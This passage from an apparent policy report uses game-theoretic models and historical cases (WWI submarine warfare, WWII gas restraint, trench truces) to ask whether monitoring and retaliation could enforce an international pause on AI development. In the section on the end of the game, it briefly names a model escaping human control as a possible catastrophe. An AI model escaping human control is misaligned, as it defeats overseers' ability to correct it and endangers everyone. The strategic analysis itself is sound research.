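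The United States declared war on 6 April. Its army was slow to arrive, as Holtzendorff had predicted, with 225,000 men in France by the end of 1917. By the following summer, American troops were landing at 10,000 a day. Holtzendorff had arranged for the crews of German ships stuck in American ports since 1914 to disable them, but almost half of the troops the US Navy escorted crossed in those ships.

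In April 1917 the outcome was still uncertain. Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal Navy, told an American admiral that Germany would win unless the shipping losses stopped. When asked for a solution, he answered, "Absolutely none that we can see now." A larger German submarine fleet might have done better, since Germany had only 111 submarines at the start and, by Herwig's estimate, about 32 on patrol at a time.

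The gain from this violation turned out to be limited, but the German government had acted on the gain it expected. An agreement on AI would likewise have to deter governments that believe a violation would be decisive, even if they are wrong.

### Why a lead in AI could last

A developer that trains in secret for six months and stops when its rival finds out keeps the model, the data and everything its researchers learned. Its lead may also grow, because a better model can speed up the research that produces the next one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, raises the possibility that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one.

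The earlier calculation gave the violator a head start of constant value after discovery, but a lead may also fade or grow. Suppose the violator's monthly payoff after discovery is R + h, where h is the benefit of its head start. Each month h is multiplied by g, which is below 1 if the lead fades and above 1 if it grows. In total the head start is worth h/(1−δg), provided that δg is less than 1. A constant monthly benefit of h(1−δ)/(1−δg) would be worth the same, so in the condition for restraint, R becomes

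R + h(1−δ)/(1−δg).

With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1, δ = 0.95 and h = 1, the results are:

| The head start after discovery | Longest tolerable detection delay |
|---|---|
| Disappears at once | 13 months |
| Fades by 10% a month | 11 months |
| Stays the same | 7 months |
| Grows by 2% a month | 3 months |
| Grows by 3% a month | None |

A head start that shrinks by 10% each month does little harm to the agreement. But if the head start grows by even 3% a month, the agreement fails, because the violator does better than it would under mutual restraint no matter how soon its rival discovers the violation.

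Several things could make a lead fade. A competitor can pick up trade secrets through the leaks that Choussat and Khoja describe, or train its own model on the answers of one that the public can use. Progress may also get harder. The leader has to discover what works, while a follower already knows that something does. And chips and power stations take time to build even with better AI, so a developer with much faster researchers could still spend months waiting for computers to run their experiments on.

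A secret violation would weaken some of these checks. Competitors cannot query a model they don't know about, and a government that hid the project would also try to stop its staff from leaving or publishing. Theft would still be possible, but a thief would need to know where to look.

### How long current leads are

The best public evidence on diffusion compares the leading companies' proprietary models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

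Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag proprietary ones by about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. That length doubles every 5.5 months for proprietary models, so a 4.4-month lead is 0.8 of a doubling, or the ability to complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. The length has been doubling faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months, but the gap reopens whenever a company releases a new proprietary model.

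Leads may be longer than these averages in the fields that matter most to governments. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, the figures roughly indicate the gap between the two countries' public models. But all of these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, which a government worried about a secret project would want to know about.

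A recent discovery shows that a private lead can include knowledge of security weaknesses. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American "post-quantum" standards are unaffected.

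A state that knew of such a weakness before anyone else might be able to read some of its rivals' communications. But two developers found the weaknesses separately, so neither had this knowledge to itself for long. A third might be close to finding them too, and the statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs." It is hard to judge how close, because the companies have not published exact dates, and the gap between two American companies that compete for the same researchers is a poor guide to how soon a Chinese company would find the same weaknesses.

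How useful the discovery is also depends on how quickly others replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations would stay exposed for longer. A defence exists, as gas masks did in 1915, but this one takes months or years to put in place. A state that kept its discovery secret would also give others no reason to hurry.

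### Whether a few months could be decisive

Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks among those who have argued that sole possession of powerful AI might give its holder this advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.

The best argument for this view is that a month's lead may soon matter much more than it does now. Task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months means that the leader's models can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 21 times as long. If a month of automated research brought as much progress as a year does today, a four-month lead would equal the gap between the models of late 2022 and those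 of late 2026. A state that far ahead might break into its rival's military networks, design weapons the rival had never seen and run influence campaigns on a scale no human staff could match. It could do all of this at once, before the rival understood what had happened.

The sceptics answer that a decisive advantage requires more than better technology. Patell and Guest cite two groups of researchers and a forthcoming study by Coates for this view. The leader would have to limit the damage from its rival's retaliation to a level it could accept, which is extremely difficult against a nuclear power. Suppose the rival can launch 100 warheads, and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that to 10%, the leader would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead. It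 could not safely test the whole system in advance, and it would have to build the interceptors, sensors or drones in large numbers without alarming its rival.

Germany's submarine campaign of 1917 supports the sceptics. Germany had launched its first submarine in 1906, but eleven years later it still had too few on patrol to starve Britain. Similarly, if an AI designed a perfect submarine detector, its owner would still have to build and deploy it. The analogy is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factories, although a navy can limit its missile submarines' exposure by isolating them from ordinary networks.

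Leads of three to seven months exist today and have not been decisive. The sceptics and their opponents mostly disagree about a future in which research moves much faster, and current measurements can't settle that. On the evidence so far, the sceptics have the better case that a lead would not let one side overpower a nuclear state within months. Their case is weaker over several years, or if one side could keep compounding its lead while the other made no progress.

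But a violation is worth committing whenever it gains more than mutual restraint offers, even if the gain isn't decisive. An intelligence advantage, dominance in a few industries or a stronger position in the next crisis over Taiwan could raise T enough to break an agreement between governments that never expected to overpower each other.

### Promises from a side about to become stronger

The side that is ahead might try to keep the peace by promising not to exploit its lead. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained why such promises often fail. A state that expects to become much stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but both know it will have no reason to honour them once it can impose terms that suit it better. So the rival may prefer to fight while it still can, even if each side judges the other's strength accurately.

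A simple calculation shows how badly a large shift can damage a bargain. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 a month. By fighting now, the declining state could secure 0.4 a month for good, after the costs of war. If it waits one month, its rival will be strong enough to leave it only 0.1. With δ = 0.95, fighting is worth

0.4/(1−0.95) = 8.

If the rising state gives up everything this month, waiting is worth

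1 + 0.95 × 0.1/(1−0.95) = 2.9.

Even if the rising state handed over all of this month's benefits, that would not be nearly enough. It would have to give up some of its future power or make a promise it could not later break. An agreement to slow AI development could help by preventing the shift in power, but a secret violation would bring the problem back.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States, if it won the race, could show its rivals that it would not threaten their survival. They call this "restraint", but it means restraint in using a lead, not a mutual pause. They model it as a game in which only the leading state knows whether it is aggressive. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

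Spending money to prove good intentions does not work in this game. An aggressive state would pay just as readily as a peaceful one, since it has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is strong enough to win. Promising to spend money later, whatever happens, fails for the same reason.

A public promise that would be embarrassing to break is somewhat better. In the basic model, though, it reassures the rival only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from exploiting its advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries would have lost much of their leverage. The people in power may also change, or may want more once they could have it.

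They see more promise in physical penalties. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. But it is hard to find a deposit valuable enough, because powerful AI could make its owner so rich that even a very large deposit would look small, and it might help its owner take the deposit back by force. Weapons or AI systems that cannot take part in a first strike would be a stronger guarantee, but nobody knows how to build them reliably or how to prove to a rival that no others exist.

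Patell and Guest are more optimistic when the rival is uncertain. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it to destroy other states. In their model, the rival loses c if it fights a preventive war and a larger amount, V, if it is overpowered. It should therefore attack only if the chance of being overpowered exceeds c/V. Suppose being overpowered is five times as bad as the war, so that the threshold is 20%. If the rival gives each of the three steps a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of being overpowered is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, and it attacks. If American promises and safeguards lower the chance of the third step to 40%, the total falls to just under 20%, and it waits. Weak assurances could therefore prevent a war, even if no assurance would convince a rival that was sure it would be overpowered.

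Depositing chips might also work for a mutual pause. If both countries kept most of their chips where a third party could shut them down, a violator would lose much of its ability to build on what it had gained. But it would keep the model it had already trained and could run it on whatever chips it still had at home.

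## Answering a violation in time

A government that discovers a violation needs to respond strongly and quickly enough to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. An army with a stock of gas shells is ready to do this. A developer that has kept to a pause would have to restart the research it had stopped, while the violator continued its own.

### Gas in reserve

At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) describes how both prepared to use it anyway. If either had attacked with gas, the other could have replied with its own within days. Such a reply hits the army that broke the rule and cancels much of its advantage, because both armies then have to fight in masks. The violator can also hardly mistake the reason for it.

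The Allies kept gas weapons for retaliation close to the front. In December 1943, German bombs hit the American supply ship *John Harvey* in the harbour of Bari, in southern Italy. The ship was carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. Gas spread through the water and over the town. According to Legro, some 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from gas poisoning. The Allies tried to hide what had happened and, when that failed, prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first.

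That was their policy throughout the war, according to EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey. The review also notes that Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1936 and Japan used it against China. Neither Ethiopia nor China had much ability to retaliate in kind.

A stronger ally could threaten to retaliate on a victim's behalf, but it would have to trust the victim's report. In 1942, when Stalin feared a German gas attack, Churchill promised that Britain would retaliate if one came. The British Chiefs of Staff were alarmed, partly because they could not check whether a Soviet report of an attack was true.

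### Did the threat of retaliation do the work?

Legro doubts that fear of retaliation explains this restraint. Both armies played down incidents, even though gas gave an advantage to whoever struck first and nervous armies might have seized on them as a reason to start. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. The German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. Their superiors conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and took no further action.

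Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning a military's settled beliefs about how to fight. German doctrine depended on fast armoured advances, which gas would have slowed. British army officers disliked gas because it brought civilian chemists into their work, and the Royal Air Force did not want to give up high explosives to make room for it. But the air force had spent two decades preparing to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, and when German aircraft hit London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin. The comparison is persuasive because both kinds of accident happened between the same enemies in the same war, so the stakes can't explain why only one kind led to escalation. Legro argues more broadly in *Cooperation under Fire* that such cultures shaped what governments wanted more than the balance of power or international norms did.

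This is good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence against deterrence. Halder seems to have buried the Jaslo incident because he feared it would start a gas war, which is how a deterred general would behave. In 1942 the British army ignored Japan's use of gas in China because responding might have brought gas attacks on poorly protected India. Legro points out that the Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger, which does look more like culture than calculation. But *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) gives several reasons for German restraint. Germany was short of raw materials and could not yet deliver many of its newest agents, and fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced its armed forces.

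The most likely reading is that retaliation deterred armies that already expected little from gas. In this report's notation, T was only slightly above C, if at all. The case therefore offers little reassurance that retaliation would deter a violation with a large expected gain. Legro's theory is not reassuring about AI either, because a company that exists to build more capable models resembles the bomber force more than the gas troops. Its leaders might readily treat a doubtful incident as proof that a rival had cheated.

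### Catching up with a paused leader

The nearest thing to a reply in kind is to resume development. The violator still has its new model, and training a better one can take months. Resuming may also increase a shared risk, because both countries would then be racing to build systems that neither may be able to control.

Gan calculates how long the victim would have. In the main example, two countries agree to pause, and the follower, which is six months behind, secretly carries on. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. It also learns from what the leader has already discovered, and this closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. (Here δ is the rate at which knowledge diffuses. It is not the discount factor δ of the earlier calculations.) If the gap is G, it shrinks by a + δG a month. Starting from a gap of G₀, after t months it is

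G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

This reaches zero at the catch-up time

T* = ln(1+u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio of what the follower learns from the leader to what it discovers for itself when the leader stops is u. If u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132 a month, the follower's catch-up time T* is ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months, which is twice its six-month lag. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower has less to copy as it draws closer, so it makes the final progress mostly through its own slower research.

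Gan's full simulation also lets research speed up as models improve and computing power grows. Gan fits it to the same lag and the same 12 months, which requires a δ of 0.106. At that value, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

During a pause on capability research, both countries could still install chips to serve customers or do safety research. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of the research it could support doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause because neither country is developing them. But a follower that starts cheating after two years can do research four times as fast as it could have at the start. In the simple formula, a quadruples, u falls from 3.9 to just under 1, and the catch-up time falls to about 5 months.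 The full simulation gives 5.74 months.

A government that measured only the gap between the models would not notice that it was losing time. It could avoid the loss by also negotiating a freeze on new chips, since the time shrinks only because research capacity grows. Gan takes that growth as given.

### How much monitoring the window requires

The victim must learn of the violation before the response window closes. Let w be the length of the window, which Gan defines as the catch-up time minus the time the victim needs to restart. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret advance, in findings a month. The chance that no finding comes in time is e^(−mw). In that case the violator gets T, and otherwise the victim restarts and the violator gets R. Cheating does not pay if

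e^(−mw)T + (1−e^(−mw))R ≤ C,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T−R)/(C−R)].

If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring, m. Each unit costs a country η, so the country will pay for the monitoring only if the total cost, ηm, is no more than C − R, its gain from mutual restraint compared with a race.

With Gan's payoffs (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6) and η = 27, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The two limits are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

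| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Cost to each country of the monitoring needed | What is left of the 1.5 gained by avoiding a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one of the two countries would no longer agree to continue. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign it if monitoring cost twice as much.

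Monitoring at the minimum level would catch only 32% of violators in time. That figure is (T−C)/(T−R), the same ratio that set the tolerable detection delay earlier. This detection rate is enough to make cheating not worthwhile on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. At the start of the pause, the two countries would catch a violator in time in just under half of cases even if they spent everything the agreement was worth on monitoring. A government that believed a successful violation would end its independence might reasonably refuse to accept that risk.

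If the leader needs one month to restart, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to 14.8, and if it needs two, to 10.9. A country could cut the delay by keeping a team, code and chips ready, much as the Allies shipped gas to Italy. But a rival could easily mistake a team on standby for a secret project.

### Near equals

Rivals of similar strength have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader doesn't depend on copying, so it doesn't slow down as the gap closes. In Gan's model, such a follower would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the countries could not begin an agreement at the original price of monitoring, though they could at half that price.

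If the two countries' models are equally capable, any secret progress puts the violator ahead. The length of the window for an agreement then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as a country makes in the first 12 months of full-speed development, an agreement can last until month 12.4. If 6 months' worth is enough, no agreement can start.

How long the agreement lasts also depends on the expected outcome of an open race. The main example assumes that each country would win half of the strategic control. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would have less to gain from restraint and more reason to cheat, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

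### Matched safety research

Countries can also extend an agreement by making it more valuable. In Gan's main example, the follower's safety research adds knowledge at half the leader's rate. Suppose the agreement requires the follower to match the leader's rate, and inspectors verify that it does. In a simulated 36-month pause, this cuts the global risk of catastrophe by 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk used in the payoffs for mutual restraint, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring is worth more, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

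The follower could catch up just as fast. The benefit comes entirely from giving both countries more to lose, and it disappears if verifying the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than about 27%.

### When the threat to resume is empty

The victim will restart only if R is greater than S, and that depends on how Gan builds the payoffs. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing costs 0.8, and waiting costs 0.2. A victim that restarts gets half the control, and one that keeps waiting gets none:

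R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The victim therefore restarts. But if the risk from a two-sided race were above about 53%, with everything else unchanged, R would fall below S, and the victim would rather come second than join a race that would probably end in disaster. A violator that knew this would have no reason to fear discovery, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

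Gan finds that this happens with the risks in the simulation itself, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then sustain itself until month 10.4, but it would need some other support for the first six months. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

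Gas was less of a problem in this respect. A gas war would have been terrible for both sides, but replying to a first attack did not risk destroying the country that replied.

### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan has no evidence for how much the two countries value survival and control. The simulation also takes its main inputs, including the follower's lag and the catch-up time, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the result is less sensitive to the assumptions than the date is. The window shrinks during the pause in every variation Gan tabulates that starts with a window. But if computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the last workable date is month 10.9.

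The strongest assumption is still that being overtaken is decisive. In the simulation, even a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating. The model therefore assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it to coerce its rival before either reached that milestone.

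The model also favors the agreement by assuming, as the first inequality for restraint does, that a violator caught in time keeps no head start. If the violator keeps enough of one to get 1.5 instead of 1.0, ξ rises to ln(1.7), or 0.53, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 months to about 9.6. On Gan's figures for the window, the agreement would then fail in about the ninth month.

### Export controls and sanctions

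A government could also respond by restricting the sale of AI chips or the machines that make them. This is easy to keep proportionate, since the government can restrict more or fewer products, but it is slow because the violator can keep using the chips it already has. In Gan's simulation, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the 12-month catch-up time, even when the restriction applies from the start. Protecting the leader's research well enough to halve the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months.

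Export controls therefore work better as a precaution than as a reply, but a government can't threaten to impose controls that are already in force. It could relax them as part of an agreement and threaten to restore them after a violation. That threat would be fairly credible, because the government has already shown it will bear the cost. However, the rival would keep any chips it bought while the controls were relaxed.

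Broader economic sanctions take even longer to hurt, but they don't have to take effect within the response window. With Gan's payoffs, a penalty worth more than 0.7 (T − C) would deter a violation even if it came years later, provided the violator was sure to suffer it. However, governments often tire of sanctions that damage their own trade. A state with a decisive advantage could also force others to lift the sanctions, so they are a poor answer to a bid for dominance, though a plausible one to a violation with a limited gain.

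### Threatening to disable the project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose threatening to deny a violator its gain, an approach they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival's AI project as a threat to its survival would disable the project, starting with covert sabotage and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. They think rivals will make such threats anyway, and that governments should try to make the threats more predictable.

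*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state acts before its rival uses the AI, and it does not copy what the rival did, so MAIM is not reciprocity. But states could threaten the same action to enforce a pause, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations.

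Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would be effective because frontier data centres are too large and hot to move underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, replies that sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. A developer whose training run was sabotaged could resume from the last good copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue at a slower pace.

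A delay caused by sabotage could still be valuable under an agreement to pause. If the leader needed two months to restart, sabotage that stopped the violator's work for that long would make up for the lost time. The threat of sabotage would then support the threat to resume, and would not have to be enough on its own. It would still depend on early warning. Some researchers think that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years.

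Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the objection about proportion in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. They call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an attempt at total dominance is itself coercive and that stopping it is self-defence. This argument is much weaker when the target is an ambiguous training run than when it is a state clearly close to dominance, and a government is more likely to face the ambiguous case. A treaty could help by listing the responses it permits to each kind of violation, although a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory would be dangerous whatever the treaty allowed.

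A state might not carry out its threat, and its rival might not give way even if it did. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a Chinese threat against a project in the United States. China might fear American retaliation, or believe it could catch up without an attack. The United States could also advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless at about 70%. If it did, Delaney sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the threat would succeed. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that a threat can probably fail even when each step is more likely than not.

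Rehman and colleagues also point out that a state loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to extend to targets outside AI, which would make it more frightening and more likely to start a war. Both objections are weaker when the rivals already have an agreement. A violator whose project fails would then lose the benefits of mutual restraint as well as the project, so it would have been better off complying.

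Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that MAIM could work the way nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja say one of his reasons is that a victim may not be able to tell who attacked it, and they reply that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who is responsible. That may be true in a race, but anonymity is a weakness when sabotage is meant to answer a violation, because training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that doesn't know it is being punished can't tell what it has to stop doing.

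Sabotage also works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience gives a rival less reason to strike first, but it would protect a cheating developer as well as an honest one. Two governments that relied on sabotage to enforce a pause would have to leave their own data centres open to attack, and criminals and other countries could exploit the same weaknesses.

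## Repeated encounters and the risk of a last one

Retaliation deters a violation by making the violator's future worse, so it can work only while both sides expect a future worth protecting. Enemies in a long war usually have such a future, but rivals in AI may not if a single step could decide the contest.

### Why a known ending undoes restraint

Suppose two rivals agree to pause for 24 months and know that both will race afterwards, whatever happens. In month 24 neither has anything to lose by breaking the pause, so each expects the other to break it. Restraint in month 23 therefore can't secure the other's restraint in month 24, so both break the pause in month 23 as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier month, so the pause never starts.

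The argument is fragile, because it needs each side to be certain that the other reasons this way. Suppose one side thinks there is a chance p that its rival will keep the limit until somebody breaks it, and that otherwise the rival will cheat from the start. Take the standard payoffs, ignore discounting, and let each side notice a violation after a month. In an agreement of n months, keeping the limit until the last month earns 2(n−1) more than cheating throughout if the rival is honest, and 1 less if it isn't. Waiting is therefore at least as good if

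p ≥ 1/(2n−1).

For 24 months, that is about 2%. A small chance that the rival is honest makes restraint worth starting, but a side that reasons this way still plans to cheat at the end.

### Truces in the trenches

On the Western Front in the First World War, infantry units often faced the same enemies for weeks, and some opposing units stopped trying to kill each other. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented these truces using letters, archives and interviews with veterans. Axelrod then made them the best-known historical example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) reviews both accounts.

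Some truces were complete, while others covered only mealtimes or places that both sides treated as safe. Each side could see and hear whether the other was keeping to the arrangement. Soldiers showed what they could do if provoked, for instance by shooting accurately at a harmless barn. When one side broke a truce, the other typically hit back about three times as hard. Units rotated, so a unit about to leave the line knew its last day there and, by backward induction, had nothing to lose by opening fire. But experienced soldiers taught the local rules to newcomers, and the rules often lasted much longer than any one soldier's time at the front.

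Senior commanders opposed the truces, but soldiers could obey an order to fire and deliberately miss. Raids on enemy trenches were harder to fake, because headquarters could check for prisoners if a raid succeeded and casualties if it failed. In Axelrod's account, a policy of frequent raids forced both sides into real attacks and retaliation, and the truces collapsed. The soldiers understood this, and one wrote a story in which British troops, under orders to raid, offer the Germans money and a dog in exchange for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but hand over a fresh corpse on condition that it gets a decent burial.

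Northcott and Alexandrova think the prisoner's dilemma explains very little of this. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the model doesn't explain why they formed in some places and not others. Ashworth explained this by the type of unit involved. Truces formed overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units went on fighting. Two players using tit-for-tat would never break a truce, but soldiers often did. Soldiers also came to feel a moral duty to keep truces, which the model leaves out. Besides raids, tunnelling under enemy trenches ended some truces, and so did friction between front-line infantry and other troops.

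Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, makes the more basic objection that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. In the notation used here, T was below C. Soldiers with these payoffs would have held their fire even on the last day of the war, so repetition would not explain their restraint.

Gelman may well be right about many infantrymen. But a man with nothing to gain from shooting doesn't need to be threatened, and these soldiers threatened each other and punished breaches. Gunners behind the lines could also break a truce at less risk to themselves. The infantry dealt with enemy gunners indirectly, by persuading its own artillery to shell the opposing infantry, who would then press their gunners to stop. The truces clearly involved reciprocity, but it is much less clear how much of it depended on the soldiers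 expecting to meet again.

The case is also a poor guide to restraint between states. The men who kept the truces would have suffered from a breach themselves, often within minutes, and no single shell could decide the war. Their governments faced each other for over four years, yet commanders on both sides wanted more fighting. So repetition produced restraint between some platoons but not between their armies. Researchers at rival AI companies may likewise want a slower pace than their employers do, but an employer can see from its own training logs whether they are working.

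### What a round would be in AI

In the model, a round ends when each side has seen what the other did and can respond. In AI development, a round might be a training run, a release, the period between two review dates, or a whole agreement. The choice matters because the weight on the next round falls as rounds get longer. The lengths below are only examples, and δ is set at 0.95 a month.

| A round is | Assumed length | Weight on the next round |
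|---|---|---|
| A training run | 3 months | 0.86 |
| The time between releases | 6 months | 0.74 |
| The time between reviews | 12 months | 0.54 |
| A whole agreement | 5 years | 0.05 |

If a violator faces no consequences until the next round, restraint under the standard payoffs requires a weight of at least 0.5 on that round. Rounds set by training runs or releases easily meet this threshold, and yearly reviews barely meet it. Two governments that expected to judge each other's conduct only when a five-year agreement expired would in effect be playing a single round.

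Releases are easy to see but can come months after training, so training runs are the better unit, provided that inspectors can observe them. Schelling suggested that rivals who can't trust each other with one large bargain divide it into small ones, so that neither ever has much to gain from cheating on the current one. Two countries could start with a month's pause and renew it each time inspectors confirmed that both had complied. This works only if inspectors detect violations, because an undetected project can continue through any number of renewals.

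### A game that might end in any month

The argument against relying on repetition is that AI development may have a last round. One side might gain a decisive advantage, or a model might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. After either event, nobody could punish a violation.

The reply is that nobody knows when that would happen. Repetition can sustain restraint without going on forever, as long as each round is likely enough to be followed by another. Let z be the chance each month that the game ends whatever anyone does, with both sides getting nothing afterwards. This affects restraint in the same way as the monthly chance of an honest dispute, so the condition has the same form:

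[δ(1−z)]^L ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.95:

| Chance each month that the game ends | δ(1−z) | Longest tolerable detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 13 months |
| 1% | 0.9405 | 11 months |
| 2% | 0.931 | 9 months |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 6 months |
| 10% | 0.855 | 4 months |
| 20% | 0.76 | 2 months |

If the game has a 5% chance of ending each month, it lasts 20 months on average. Restraint still holds if each side can discover and answer a violation within six months. So the reply is right that an end at an unknown date doesn't by itself make restraint impossible.

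That argument is weaker when the violation itself brings the end nearer. An outside risk shortens the game for honest and dishonest players alike, but a violator that wins the contest ends the game and escapes punishment. Suppose there is no outside risk, but each month of secret work has a 5% chance of outright victory, after which the violator earns a fixed amount every month. If that amount is 5, the same as T, the tolerable delay is again 6 months. If it is 10, the tolerable delay falls to 3 months. If it is 5 but there is also a 5% outside risk, the tolerable delay is 4 months.

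The violator can also choose its moment. It can keep the limit while victory is far off and break it when a month's work might be enough. If victory is worth 5 a month and one month of secret work has more than a 47% chance of achieving it, even discovery at the end of that month comes too late to deter. Morrow's model of war has the same weakness one step from victory. (A violation that risks a disaster for everyone is different, because the violator would suffer it too.)

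Whether repeated encounters sustain restraint depends largely on how likely each government thinks it is to win through a few months of secret work. If it accepts the sceptics' view of decisive advantage, it will think the chance is small, and repetition can sustain restraint. If it expects automated research to produce superintelligence within weeks, repetition gives little protection. The danger may also grow during a pause, because the time available to respond shrinks as computing power accumulates.

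### Whether reciprocity has begun

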